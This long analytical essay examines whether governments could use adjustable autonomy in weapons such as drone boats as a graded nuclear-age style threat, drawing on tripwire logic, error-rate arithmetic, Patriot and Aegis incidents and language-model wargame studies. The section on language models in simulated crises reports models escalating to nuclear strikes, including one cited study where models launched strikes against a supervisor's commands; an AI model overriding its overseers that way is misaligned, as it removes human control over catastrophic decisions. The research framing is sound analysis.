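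Leys imagines Congress pressing the Pentagon to replace American troops on the border between North and South Korea with autonomous sentries. The machines might fight as well as the troops, but they cannot "die heroically". An American president could accept losing them more easily, so South Korea might trust the American commitment less and build up its own forces, perhaps including nuclear weapons.

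One remedy Leys considers is to make American involvement automatic. The United States would position weapons in advance and program them to strike North Korean targets if, for example, enough North Korean troops crossed the border. To convince South Korea that Washington would not call off the weapons, the software would cut all contact with American commanders as soon as the conditions for a strike were met. This goes further than Perimeter, because the weapons would act while American leaders were alive and able to object.

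Even this arrangement does not fully commit the United States. The link stays open until the software decides, so a nervous president could switch the weapons off while North Korean troops were still gathering. Cutting the link earlier would prevent this, but it would also make it harder to stop a mistake or honour a settlement. Leys warns that a computer glitch or a large military exercise could trigger the system and start a war that might not otherwise have happened.

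### What a single line cannot do

Even a perfectly reliable tripwire doesn't make war certain, because people decide what to do after the shot. Suppose the drone boats are 90% likely to fire on a ship that crosses the line, and the chance that an incident leads to war is still 30%. Crossing then carries a 27% risk of war. With the payoffs used earlier for the strait, that is far above the 4% needed to make the target yield. But it is also above the 12% that the threatener would accept if the chance of refusal were one in four. At 27%, the threat is worth making only if the chance of refusal is below about 13%.

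A tripwire therefore suits a government that is fairly sure its opponent will stay back. Making the line clear can prevent an opponent from crossing by mistake or in the hope that the threat is empty, but it won't stop one that has already decided to fight. A government unsure which kind of opponent it faces cannot start with a small risk and watch the reaction, because a single tripwire is either on or off.

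Tripwires are also better at stopping an opponent than at making it reverse. Schwartz and Horowitz note that scholars generally consider it harder to compel an opponent to act than to deter it, because a government that complies has visibly given in. A line ahead of the second state's warships might stop their advance, but it would not make them leave. To force them out, the boats would need a rule such as "fire on any ship still in the strait at noon on Friday". If the second government were still arguing at noon, or one of its ships had engine trouble, the boats would fire anyway. Deterring and compelling can also be hard to tell apart when both sides claim the same water, since the second state may regard an order to come no closer as a demand to give up part of its territory.

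Errors matter more when nobody can cancel the response. RAND lists a mistaken indication of attack by Dead Hand as one of three ways an accidental nuclear launch could happen. Leaving a tripwire off until a crisis reduces the time during which it could fire in error. A system with a 0.1% chance per day of firing in error has about a 26% chance of doing so over 300 days and about a 1% chance over a ten-day crisis. But Blair thought Perimeter's accident risk clearly rose in a crisis. If jamming and extra ship movements made the daily chance ten times higher, the chance over ten days would be almost 10%.

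A defender of tripwires can reply that a government may lay several in sequence. The boats might shadow a warship at ten kilometres, fire a warning shot at five, aim at its engines at two and try to sink it at one. Each response is fixed, but the opponent still faces increasingly dangerous steps. The danger grows mainly when the opponent moves forward, so a long stalemate is safer than it would be with boats that might fire at any time.

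This provides much of what a graded threat offers, but an opponent who stops at six kilometres can stay there indefinitely under little pressure, or cross the outer lines to learn how the boats behave. Every extra line needs its own rule and sensors, which gives the system another way to make a mistake, although a mistaken warning shot does less harm than a mistaken sinking. If the government responds to a stalemate by moving the lines outwards, it is again adjusting its settings during a crisis, and the opponent has to notice each change and believe it.

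## The case that adjusting autonomy adds danger without leverage

A graded threat and a tripwire both need an opponent who notices the danger, has time to think about it and can still escape it by giving way. Sceptics doubt that an opponent facing autonomous weapons would meet these conditions. In *When Speed Kills* (2019), Horowitz examined how the weapons' faster operations and reduced human control over choices in battle affect crises. He also considered the uncertainty created by opaque software.

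Most sceptics ask whether autonomous weapons make crises more dangerous, but not whether a government could exploit the danger. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, however, Johnson (2023) applied Schelling's idea directly and concluded that the risks to nuclear-armed states "preclude any likely bargaining benefits". Johnson acknowledged that this reasoning, like Schelling's, was mostly deductive.

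### Time to yield

One argument starts from the pace of fighting:

1. A threat of shared risk gains something only if the opponent can give way before the disaster happens.
2. A government needs hours or days to notice a danger, argue about it, decide to yield and get the order to its forces.
3. Autonomous forces can go from first contact to a serious battle in seconds or minutes.
4. Therefore a clash between such forces leaves no time to yield, and the risk of one wins no concessions.

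Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, worry about two swarms facing each other at close range in a severe crisis. Their software would have a split second to react to signs of an attack by evading or shooting back, so a glint of sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame could start a battle. Cold War warning systems made similar mistakes, once because of sunlight reflected off clouds and once because someone had accidentally loaded a training tape. But missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours, so people had time to find that the alarms were false.

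Speed may also affect how leaders use the time they have. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, argue that leaders may escalate early if they fear losing before they can recognise defeat. In remarks reported in NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz noted that fighting at machine speed can hasten defeat as well as victory. Johnson adds that a government in a crisis must show that it is determined but will hold fire for now, and that time pressure tends to filter out such subtle signals.

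A defender of brinkmanship can reply that speed matters only once the shooting starts. Schelling's climber would also fall in seconds, and his partner could not save herself by giving in during the fall, so she has to decide while he is still standing near the edge. Similarly, the second government would deliberate while the drone boats were in their looser mode, before anyone had fired. If the hazard rate is 1% a day, it has a 98% chance of deliberating for two days without a war.

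The reply refutes the argument as stated, because the length of the battle does not determine how long the target has to decide beforehand. But a narrower version holds, because even a target that yields bears some risk while it decides and withdraws. This risk narrows the workable range from both ends, as does any risk that remains after the target yields. The table uses the strait example with a hazard rate of 1% a day.

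| Time the target needs to yield | Risk during that time | Workable range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4% to 12% |
| Half a day | 0.5% | 4.5% to 10.5% |
| One day | 1% | 5% to 9% |
| Two days | 2% | None, because both limits are 6% |

At 1% an hour, the range would vanish if the opponent needed just two hours to back down, and few governments could abandon a territorial claim that quickly. The threat can therefore work only if the boats are dangerous over a week or so but not over a single day. The first government could announce the looser mode two days in advance so that its opponent could deliberate in safety, but that would set a deadline and bring back the problems that a steadily growing risk was supposed to avoid.

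Speed could also shorten the pause after an incident, when leaders can still decide not to go to war. Suppose automated return fire turned one shot into a battle before either government heard about it, and raised the chance that an incident leads to war from the earlier 30% to 70%. With a 20% chance of an incident, the shared risk would rise from 6% to 14%, which is more than the threatener would accept. The threatener could compensate by making incidents less likely, but only if it knew how much the speed had raised the risk.

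Automation can sometimes give leaders more time to consider their response instead, as Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* about software that recognises a missile launch sooner. This is a good defence of automated warning systems, but it does little to justify a rule that lets a boat fire without approval.

### Danger the opponent does not perceive

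A threat's leverage depends on how much risk the target thinks it faces, but the government making the threat has to bear the actual risk. If the drone boats create an 8% chance of war and the second government thinks the chance is 2%, it will keep its ships where they are, and the first government will have run an 8% risk for nothing. If opponents usually underestimate the danger, loosening the settings will usually add more danger than leverage.

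One reason to expect this is that a system's level of autonomy is not directly observable, as Horowitz's 2026 article notes. Horowitz and colleagues say that a state that automates its response but cannot prove it is like a driver in the game of chicken who has torn out the steering wheel but cannot throw it out of the window, so the other driver does not know it is gone.

Johnson describes two psychological biases that lead people to underestimate the risk of accidents in a crisis. Leaders overrate their own control over events and, as Pauly and McDermott also noted, see adversaries as more centrally directed than they are. A second government with both biases would assume that the first had its boats under tight control, whatever it had announced, and so would worry too little about an accidental shot. If a boat then fired by mistake, the same belief would make the shot look as if it had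 been ordered. The biases would reduce the first government's leverage before an incident and increase the danger after one, as the sceptics predict.

The threatener can also misjudge how dangerous its own settings are. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft. Horowitz and colleagues note that people had the final say over firing in both cases but trusted incorrect signals from the automated radar. Army researchers described an "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". If the officers on the command ship approve whatever the software recommends, "ask before firing" may be nearly as dangerous as "fire unless stopped". Switching from the first to the second would then add little real risk, although it might still frighten an opponent.

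Misperception can help the threatener as well as hurt it. A target that believed the risk was 8% when it was really 2% might yield to a threat that exposed the threatener to little risk. Horowitz suggests in a 2026 article when each mistake is more likely. People often overrate a new technology at first. They may then trust it too little, especially after accidents, until experience brings their expectations into line with its performance. As an example of excessive distrust, Horowitz cites Union generals in the American Civil War who preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loading ones.

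Horowitz's model is notional and concerns how states adopt AI in nuclear forces. Applied to the strait, it suggests that while people overrate the software, an opponent would think the boats too reliable to fire by mistake and feel little pressure, even though accidents were fairly likely. Once accidents had made people wary, the same level of autonomy might frighten the opponent more than it should. The sceptics' objection would therefore be strongest when the weapons are new.

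A defender can also reply that the threatener can announce the change and demonstrate the boats in exercises. Whether the opponent could verify the setting is a separate question, but the opponent doesn't need to be certain. In the strait example, it only has to believe that the risk is above 4%. The objection therefore doesn't rule out brinkmanship, but it means that a government can't infer its leverage from the danger it has created.

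### A risk that neither side set

The remaining argument is that when two automated forces react to each other, a commander who adjusts one side's settings does not really control the risk. Each government chooses the rules for its own weapons, but what happens when the weapons meet depends on both sets of rules. Neither government knows the other's software or can rehearse against it, so neither has chosen the resulting risk.

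Altmann and Sauer point out that civilian software already produces runaway interactions like this. In April 2011, the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon reached $23.7 million because two sellers' pricing programs were reacting to each other. Suppose one program always sets its price 25% above the other's, and the other always sets its price 1% below the first's. Each round multiplies both prices by about 1.24, so a $50 book costs roughly $20 million after about sixty rounds. Either rule would be harmless if the other seller's price stayed fixed. In the real case, one of the sellers eventually stepped in, and nobody had bought the book.

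On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed within minutes in the "flash crash", in which high-speed automated trading played an essential part. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) describes it as a trillion-dollar crash that lasted about 36 minutes, and compares it to automated military decisions, which would make it harder for people to step in and prevent escalation.

Altmann and Sauer focus mostly on what stopped the crash. Markets have circuit breakers, rules that suspend trading when prices move too sharply, and an authority that can impose them on everyone at once. No authority can impose such rules on states. If the first government programmed its boats to stop firing for ten minutes after any exchange of shots, the second could use those ten minutes to sink them.

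The comparison has limits. A trading program can repeat a mistake thousands of times using almost no resources, whereas a drone boat soon runs out of ammunition, so a military spiral would probably need fresh forces or angry leaders to continue. But it could do serious harm in only a few rounds of fighting, because a sunk frigate can't recover the way a share price can.

People's deliberate decisions can also create a risk that neither side intended. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, considers how AI affects three causes of inadvertent escalation drawn from the political scientist Barry Posen. Under the "security dilemma", one state's defensive steps look threatening to another. The "fog of war" leaves both sides short of reliable information, and offensive military doctrines encourage early attacks. Johnson argues that shorter decision times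 speed up each round of action and reaction and leave fewer chances to de-escalate. In the strait, the first government might loosen its boats' self-defence rules. The second might see this as preparation for an attack and turn on its ships' targeting radars. Under their new rules, the boats might treat the radar signals as hostile.

Defenders of brinkmanship can answer that Schelling's mechanism requires a danger that nobody fully controls. That answer is sound if the only objection is that the government doesn't control the outcome.

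However, the threatener still needs a rough idea of the odds. In the strait example, the risk has to be between 4% and 12%. If the interaction of the two forces could produce anything from 2% to 40%, the government cannot tell whether its threat is too weak to work or too dangerous to make. Schelling explains why a threatener should leave the outcome to chance, but not what to do without knowing how large that chance is. Estimating how far the risk would jump takes a numerical model of interacting forces.

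The argument also applies to fewer crises than it first appears. Altmann and Sauer accept that the escalation they describe would not occur against an opponent without autonomous weapons. The warships in the strait have human captains, so a runaway exchange between machines becomes possible only if the second government automates its own defences. It may well do so. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Paul Scharre expects states facing large drone swarms to respond by giving their own systems more autonomy, until people cannot effectively supervise everything the systems do.

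Johnson also argues, in favour of brinkmanship, that a government can back down with less damage to its reputation when the danger comes from outside both governments, because the crisis is then less a test of their wills. If the second government therefore lost 3 units by yielding instead of 4, a risk just above 3% would be enough to make it yield. But the first government would find it hard to present the danger as an outside force after publicly loosening the settings itself.

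### Which states would still try it

Horowitz's 2026 article gives a reason to think that some states will avoid risky uses of AI altogether. A state confident that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack has less need for the speed and endurance AI might offer, so it has less reason to accept the risk of failure. France, China, Britain and the United States have all said they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons.

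The remaining states are those that doubt their arsenals would survive or that depend heavily on nuclear weapons because their conventional forces are weaker. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might find automation more tempting, and that Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers fits the same logic. Autocracies may also accept more risk, because automation leaves fewer soldiers able to disobey. Horowitz treats these as untested predictions.

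If the predictions are right, the states with the most reason to threaten through automation are also among the least able to do it safely. Horowitz and colleagues warn that a state that fears a disarming attack may put its nuclear forces on higher alert or let field commanders decide when to launch. A fast, confusing battle between conventional drones could cause that fear.

Horowitz's argument is much weaker as a prediction about drone boats, because it concerns AI in nuclear forces. Horowitz and colleagues expect states to accept more autonomy in conventional weapons than in nuclear ones. They also mention Glenn Snyder's "stability-instability paradox", the idea that states which feel safe from nuclear attack may take more risks below the nuclear level. On that view, a secure arsenal could make a government more willing to give its boats more autonomy. The argument also doesn't cover states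 without nuclear weapons, many of which could obtain such boats. Altmann and Sauer expect autonomous weapons to spread easily because much of the technology is civilian and software is easy to copy. They also worry that swarms give an advantage to whoever strikes first.

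## Do small changes in autonomy produce small changes in risk?

A graded threat needs steps of the right size. In the strait, the threat works only while the risk of war is between 4% and 12%, so a change of mode that took the risk from 3% to 26% would skip the workable range altogether. The size of each step depends on three quantities:

hazard rate = encounters per day × chance of a wrongful shot per encounter × chance that the shot leads to war

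An encounter is any occasion on which a boat's software has to classify a nearby vessel as a target or not. A wrongful shot is one that the government would not have ordered, either because the software made a mistake or because it followed its rule at a bad moment. If the hazard rate stays the same and one encounter does not affect the next, the risk over t days is

risk = 1 − e^(−hazard rate × t),

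where e is about 2.718. When the risk is small, this is nearly the same as multiplying the hazard rate by the number of days.

Suppose the boats have 200 encounters a day, 30% of wrongful shots lead to war, and the crisis lasts five days. These numbers and the error rates below are invented.

| Approval rule | Wrongful shots | Hazard rate per day | Risk over five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer approves each shot | 1 in 100,000 encounters | 0.06% | 0.3% |
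| A boat fires unless an officer stops it | 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| A boat fires and nobody can stop it | 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 25.9% |

None of the three settings is workable. The first two are too safe to make the opponent yield, and the last is too dangerous for the government to use. A workable setting would need an error rate between about 1 in 7,300 and 1 in 2,300.

With other numbers, one of the settings could fall inside the range. But the chance is only about even when neighbouring settings differ by a factor of ten, because the top of the range is only about three times the bottom.

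### Finer steps from numbers, area and time

A commander can leave the boats on "fire unless stopped" and instead change the number of patrols or the area they cover. Doubling either would roughly double the encounters.

| Change from "fire unless stopped" | Total risk |
|---|---|
| No change, five days | 3.0% |
| Twice as many encounters | 5.8% |
| Three times as many encounters | 8.6% |
| Ten days instead of five | 5.8% |
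| Five of the forty boats in the loosest mode | 6.2% |
| All forty boats in the loosest mode | 25.9% |

So a commander with a coarse switch can still change the risk in small steps by using it on a few boats at a time. Switching the whole fleet for a short time works less well. One day in the loosest mode also carries a 5.8% risk, but the target would have to decide and withdraw within about eight hours, because after that the risk it faced while complying would have reached 2%, which leaves no workable range.

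American officials have treated a weapon's search area and mission length as sources of risk in their own right. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, gives an example in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System was a flying weapon that could travel up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles for missile launchers and attack any it recognised. It tested successfully, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially if the search area grew or the mission lasted longer. They saw more risk in a larger area even though the software's freedom to choose targets would be the same.

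The three quantities in the formula can also affect one another. If the same two officers had to supervise eighty boats instead of forty, they would probably miss more mistakes. If the error rate rose by 50%, doubling the patrols would bring the risk to 8.6% instead of 5.8%. That increase would still be usable, but it would be twice as large as the commander intended.

### How many trials it would take

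A government can aim for the workable range only if it knows roughly how often its boats fire wrongly. If the true error rate is w, the chance of getting through n trials without a wrongful shot is (1 − w)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs enough trials to bring this chance below 5%:

(1 − 0.0001)^n < 0.05, so n must be about 30,000.

That is 150 days of encounters at the crisis's pace without a failure. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials.

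A safety test only has to set an upper limit on a weapon's error rate, but brinkmanship also requires showing that the weapon errs often enough to be frightening. Establishing that the rate lies between 1 in 7,300 and 1 in 2,300 would take roughly 60,000 trials, with about 15 wrongful shots among them. A procurement board that saw this result would probably cancel the programme.

Simulators can run that many trials cheaply, but the trials have to resemble the crisis. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) warns that an AI system's performance can fall sharply when conditions differ from those in its training, even if the difference looks irrelevant to a person. Repeatedly tuning the system to one test environment can make this worse. For example, developers might train a weapon on many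 landscapes but test and adjust it only in temperate Europe, which would make it perform worse in the tropics.

Conditions also change most during a crisis. ARI, an advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, says in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that AI models are most fragile, and operators most inclined to trust them, in the situations where autonomy is most useful. If jamming cuts the link to the command ship, the AI may make more errors just as the officers lose their ability to correct them.

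The hazard rate may not even be constant. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, describes a timing error in the American Patriot missile-defence system that grew the longer its computer ran. During the 1991 Gulf War, a battery that had been running for a long time failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 soldiers in their barracks. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the system for so long without rebooting it. Someone who tested the system for an hour at a time might never have seen the problem.

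### One fault in forty boats

*Algorithmic Fratricide* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) warns that training data and model weights can now carry a misclassification that would once have been an engineering failure. Forty boats with the same software would all have a copy of that error, whereas forty human captains would make different mistakes.

A shared fault makes the risk unstable even if nobody changes a setting. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the boats' software has a fault that causes one wrongful shot per 1,000 encounters, and that the software never errs otherwise. The five-day risk is 25.9% if the fault exists, so the overall risk is a quarter of that, or about 6.5%, which is inside the workable range.

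If five days then pass without a wrongful shot, both governments should lower their estimate of the chance that the fault exists from 25% to about 11%. The risk for the next five days falls to 2.8%, and the threat stops working. If a boat fires wrongly and the two governments avoid war, they know that the fault exists. The risk for the next five days rises to 26%, and the threat becomes too dangerous to continue. The government would have to keep adjusting something to stay inside the range, and do so within hours after a wrongful shot.

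A shared fault can also cause several wrongful shots at once. If one jamming signal confused ten boats into firing in the same minute, the second government would find it much harder to believe the shots were accidental. The chance that the incident led to war could then be well above the model's 30%.

### The rival's settings

The second government can change the risk even if the first leaves its settings unchanged. With the first government's ships at "fire unless stopped", the five-day risk is 3%. If the second government gives its own ships an automatic mode with the same error rate, the number of wrongful shots doubles and the risk rises to 5.8%. Automatic return fire might also double the chance that a wrongful shot leads to war, which would raise the risk to 11.3%. If the second government then switched to the loosest mode, the risk would be 48%.

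These figures treat each wrongful shot as a separate event. When automated forces answer each other, one shot can set off more, and the length of the exchange depends on how strongly each side replies. Let a be the average number of shots the second side fires in reply to each shot by the first, and b the average number the first fires in reply to each shot by the second. A single mistaken shot by the first side then leads to an exchange of

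(1 + a) / (1 − a × b) shots on average, as long as a × b is below 1.

If a and b are both 0.8, the average exchange is five shots. If the second government loosens its self-defence rule so that a rises to 1.2, the average rises to 55. At 1.25 the formula has no finite answer, so the exchange tends to continue until ammunition runs out or people step in. Near that point, a small change in a rule can greatly change the length of the exchange. These averages assume that the forces can keep firing, though, and forty small boats might run out of ammunition long before the fifty-fifth shot.

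Neither government could measure a and b in advance, because that would require a realistic trial against the other's software. Leys gives the example of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which played against itself and developed strategies that experts found completely foreign. A weapon might likewise adopt a strategy of striking first that its commanders had never foreseen. Leys does not expect experience to reduce the uncertainty, because rivals keep replacing their systems, and how two older systems behaved may not predict how their successors will.

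### Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

For decades, some weapons have let operators switch between automatic and human control. The Phalanx gun's automatic mode adds little risk of war because it fires only at missiles about to hit the ship. The Aegis ship-defense system and the Patriot air-defense system have automatic modes for raids too large for people to handle. CNAS notes that both can return quickly to human control, which matters when friendly aircraft are nearby. Switching modes is easy, but Patriot's history gives reason to doubt that the resulting change in risk is small.

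In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot air defence system fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes the automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) as mostly "all-or-none". Patriot's engineers adapted the logic from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. They gave operators few chances to influence an engagement, even though Patriot works in much more crowded skies.

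In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both airmen. According to Brookings' *Understanding the Errors Introduced by Military AI Applications*, the crew acted on the system's recommendation, believing they were firing at a missile aimed at their battery. Commanders then improvised an intermediate setting, leaving Patriot in automatic mode but putting its launchers on standby so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look.

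The new setting led to the next mistake. Radar interference made the system show a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready, and its missile destroyed an American F-18. The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence, which in effect removed them from the war.

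Horowitz and colleagues described people as having the final say in both shootdowns. Hawley's account of the F-18 is more troubling because the officer either did not know what the order would do or forgot under pressure. The seemingly minor step from "standby" to "ready" took the system from being unable to fire to firing by itself. A small change to the drone boats' settings could also cause an unexpectedly large increase in risk if two settings that are harmless separately are dangerous together.

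The same history shows that risk can change while the mode stays the same. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army used less experienced Patriot crews and gave them less training. Hawley argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

The 2003 war also shows roughly how uncertain a real error rate can be. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements (18%) destroyed friendly aircraft. But the model uses the rate per encounter, which includes all the times the system correctly held its fire. Defense Science Board figures quoted in flyingpenguin's blog post *Hegseth Bans AI Safety, Three F-15E Shot Down by Friendly Fire* give 41,000 friendly flights, or about one shootdown per 20,000 flights. Many of those flights probably never came near a battery, so the rate per encounter was higher.

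Even if every flight counted, two events would be too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 5,700, a factor of thirty, while the workable range spans only a factor of three. More data will come slowly. Even after a friendly-fire incident over Kuwait in 2026, New Lines' *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* described mistaken shootdowns of jets as rare for the United States and its allies.

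### The *Stark* and the *Vincennes*

Rules of engagement can change the risk as much as autonomy can. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship did not defend itself, and its Phalanx gun was on standby. Washington then loosened its rules of engagement and made clear that captains should act on signs of hostile intent without waiting for an attack. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the *Vincennes*, a cruiser with the Aegis system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter. The crew, not the Aegis system, decided to shoot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

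Two incidents aren't enough to establish that the looser rules caused the second. The *Vincennes* was also fighting gunboats near a commercial air route, and CNAS attributes the mistake to commanders who had too much to take in at once. *Machine Failing* puts more weight on how contractors and procurement officials had developed the ship's software years earlier. Iran did not go to war with the United States over the airliner, so the model's 30% chance of war per wrongful shot may be too high.

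If commanders were overloaded, more automation might have helped. Robert Work suggests that better software for combining and processing the data might have prevented the shootdown. He adds that misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan, and that people made most of those errors. This possibility is a problem for the graded threat, which assumes that more autonomy means more danger. If the boats' software made fewer mistakes than tired officers, a government that gave the boats more autonomy to frighten its opponent would make the strait safer.

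### Language models in simulated crises

Software can also affect a crisis by advising the people in command. Military users are already trying out large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for planning and suggesting courses of action. In 2026 researchers disagreed about why these models escalate in simulated crises. Their experiments offer some evidence on whether small changes in a system's instructions produce small changes in its behaviour.

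In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model chose from a ladder of actions, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's highest action had a median score of 175, in the range for nuclear posturing. In games with a deadline, the median was 900, above the score for threatening strategic nuclear strikes. This was a large change in behaviour, although the scores are labels, so 900 isn't five times as dangerous as 175. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not have been the only cause.

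In Payne's game, a nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming one that was one to three steps higher on the escalation ladder, and the opponent was not told it was an accident. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a lower choice. An accident of the same size would have done much less harm lower on the ladder, so the danger that a given error rate adds depends on how far the crisis has escalated.

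Payne suggests that training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation that a deadline could overcome. Panda and Reddie offer another explanation in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026): most of the strategic writing that models learn from is about threats and resolve, and much less is about how to accept defeat or end a war.

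League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the escalation comes from the design of the games. In their own wargame, AI players found ways out of the crisis, even when one side had extra tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when the analysts gave that side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a list, so they can't say which difference between the games affected the outcome.

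Bias in the training text could explain a general tendency to escalate, but not why a model holds back until it has a deadline or a goal. Payne's explanation, based on a threshold, and League and Dawson's, based on goals, both fit a sudden change better, but neither has had a controlled test.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), an even smaller change, the language used, had a large effect. Models advised a nuclear-armed state whose opponent could not retaliate. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to launch in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. In a version where the state was already winning, adding an instruction to do all analysis in English raised the model's launch rate from 40% to 93%. But five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of language. The same change of wording can therefore have a large effect on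 one model and almost none on another.

Other experiments found more gradual effects. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the share of answers that chose nuclear threats or use by at most 8 percentage points. That share varied more with the state the model advised, averaging 10% for the United States and 31% for North Korea.

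The same study found that single answers were much less stable. When a model answered the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases, and in 24% the model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. This inconsistency is a serious fault in an adviser, but a government engaged in brinkmanship could use it as a source of chance if it knew the overall rate of escalation and that rate held steady in a real crisis.

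*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) comes closest to testing a gradual adjustment. It varied "temperature", a parameter that controls how random a model's output is. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 reduced the average escalation score in a wargame from 6.37 to 3.96, and lowering it to 0.01 reduced the score to 3.33. An instruction to think about de-escalation reduced the score to 2.76. These reductions were moderate and orderly, but they come from ten runs per setting on one small model. At the highest temperature, scores ranged from about 1 to 12, so a single crisis could turn out very differently from the average.

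The experiments make it likely that some settings have gradual effects on average and that others have unexpected thresholds. They are weak evidence about drone boats, because none of them varied what a weapon could do without approval, and newer models have replaced most of those tested. But they suggest that a government could not assume that small changes in a setting would have small effects in software it had not tested. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that there is still no way to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. It also cites simulations in which models launched nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands. Even an "ask before firing" setting would offer little protection if the software behaved that way.

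### A test that could settle it

League and Dawson propose running one scenario a few hundred times with one fixed model. The experimenters would separately vary whether the AI players choose moves from a list or write their own, and whether the players set their own goals or receive them. Researchers could study the drone boats the same way, with many more runs.

Researchers would put the boats' actual software in a simulated strait and change one thing at a time: the approval rule, the permitted targets, the area, the number of boats or the rival's settings. Real officers would supervise some runs, because a simulated officer who never gets tired would make the tighter modes look too safe. The trials would have to include jamming, decoys and long periods without a reboot. To estimate the error rate to within a factor of about three, the researchers would need about 15 wrongful shots at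 each setting. At the invented rates, that means roughly 15,000 encounters in the loosest mode, 150,000 in the middle one and 1.5 million in the tightest. They could then use live exercises to check whether the simulator's errors resembled real ones.

The graded threat would pass the trials if each step multiplied the error rate by less than about three, and if the settings stayed in the same order from least to most dangerous when the rival's software changed. It would fail if the error rate rose tenfold between neighbouring settings and the commander could not create intermediate levels of risk by changing numbers, area or time. It would also fail if the rival's choices affected the risk more than the commander's did. The trials could not measure the chance that a wrongful shot leads to war, because that depends on how two governments react to the deaths of their sailors.

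## Do decision-makers use autonomy settings this way in wargames?

Wargames, in which people play officials in an invented crisis, offer some evidence about whether a government would loosen the autonomy settings on its drone boats to frighten a rival. A simulator can measure how often the boats fire wrongly, but it can't show what a government would choose. A team using autonomy as a graded threat would loosen a setting because doing so added danger, make sure the other side knew, and loosen it further if the other side didn't back down. Loosening a setting is weak evidence of this by itself, because the team might only want to defend its ships faster.

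### Missile defences near the Senkakus

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes a wargame set in a future East Asia. China was the dominant power, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all of them had AI and autonomous systems, as Wong explained in a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). One of the report's main findings is that players put their systems on different autonomous settings "to signal resolve and commitment". This supports part of the case for a graded threat, because players in a simulated crisis treated the setting as a message.

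The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, published an account of the game's main moves. China opened by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from "Laoshi", China's central AI system for advising commanders. The attack achieved little because the carrier was not modern enough to depend on Laoshi. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, and set the missile defences on their warships to fully autonomous. China observed the exercise but took no other action.

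China's inaction is hard to interpret because the foundation does not say whether the Chinese players knew about the setting. If they did, it may not have worried them much, since missile defences such as the Phalanx gun mainly threaten incoming missiles. The new setting made the fleet harder to attack and may have shown that the allies were ready to fight, but it probably added little to the shared risk, so it was closer to a tripwire than to what Schelling calls brinkmanship.

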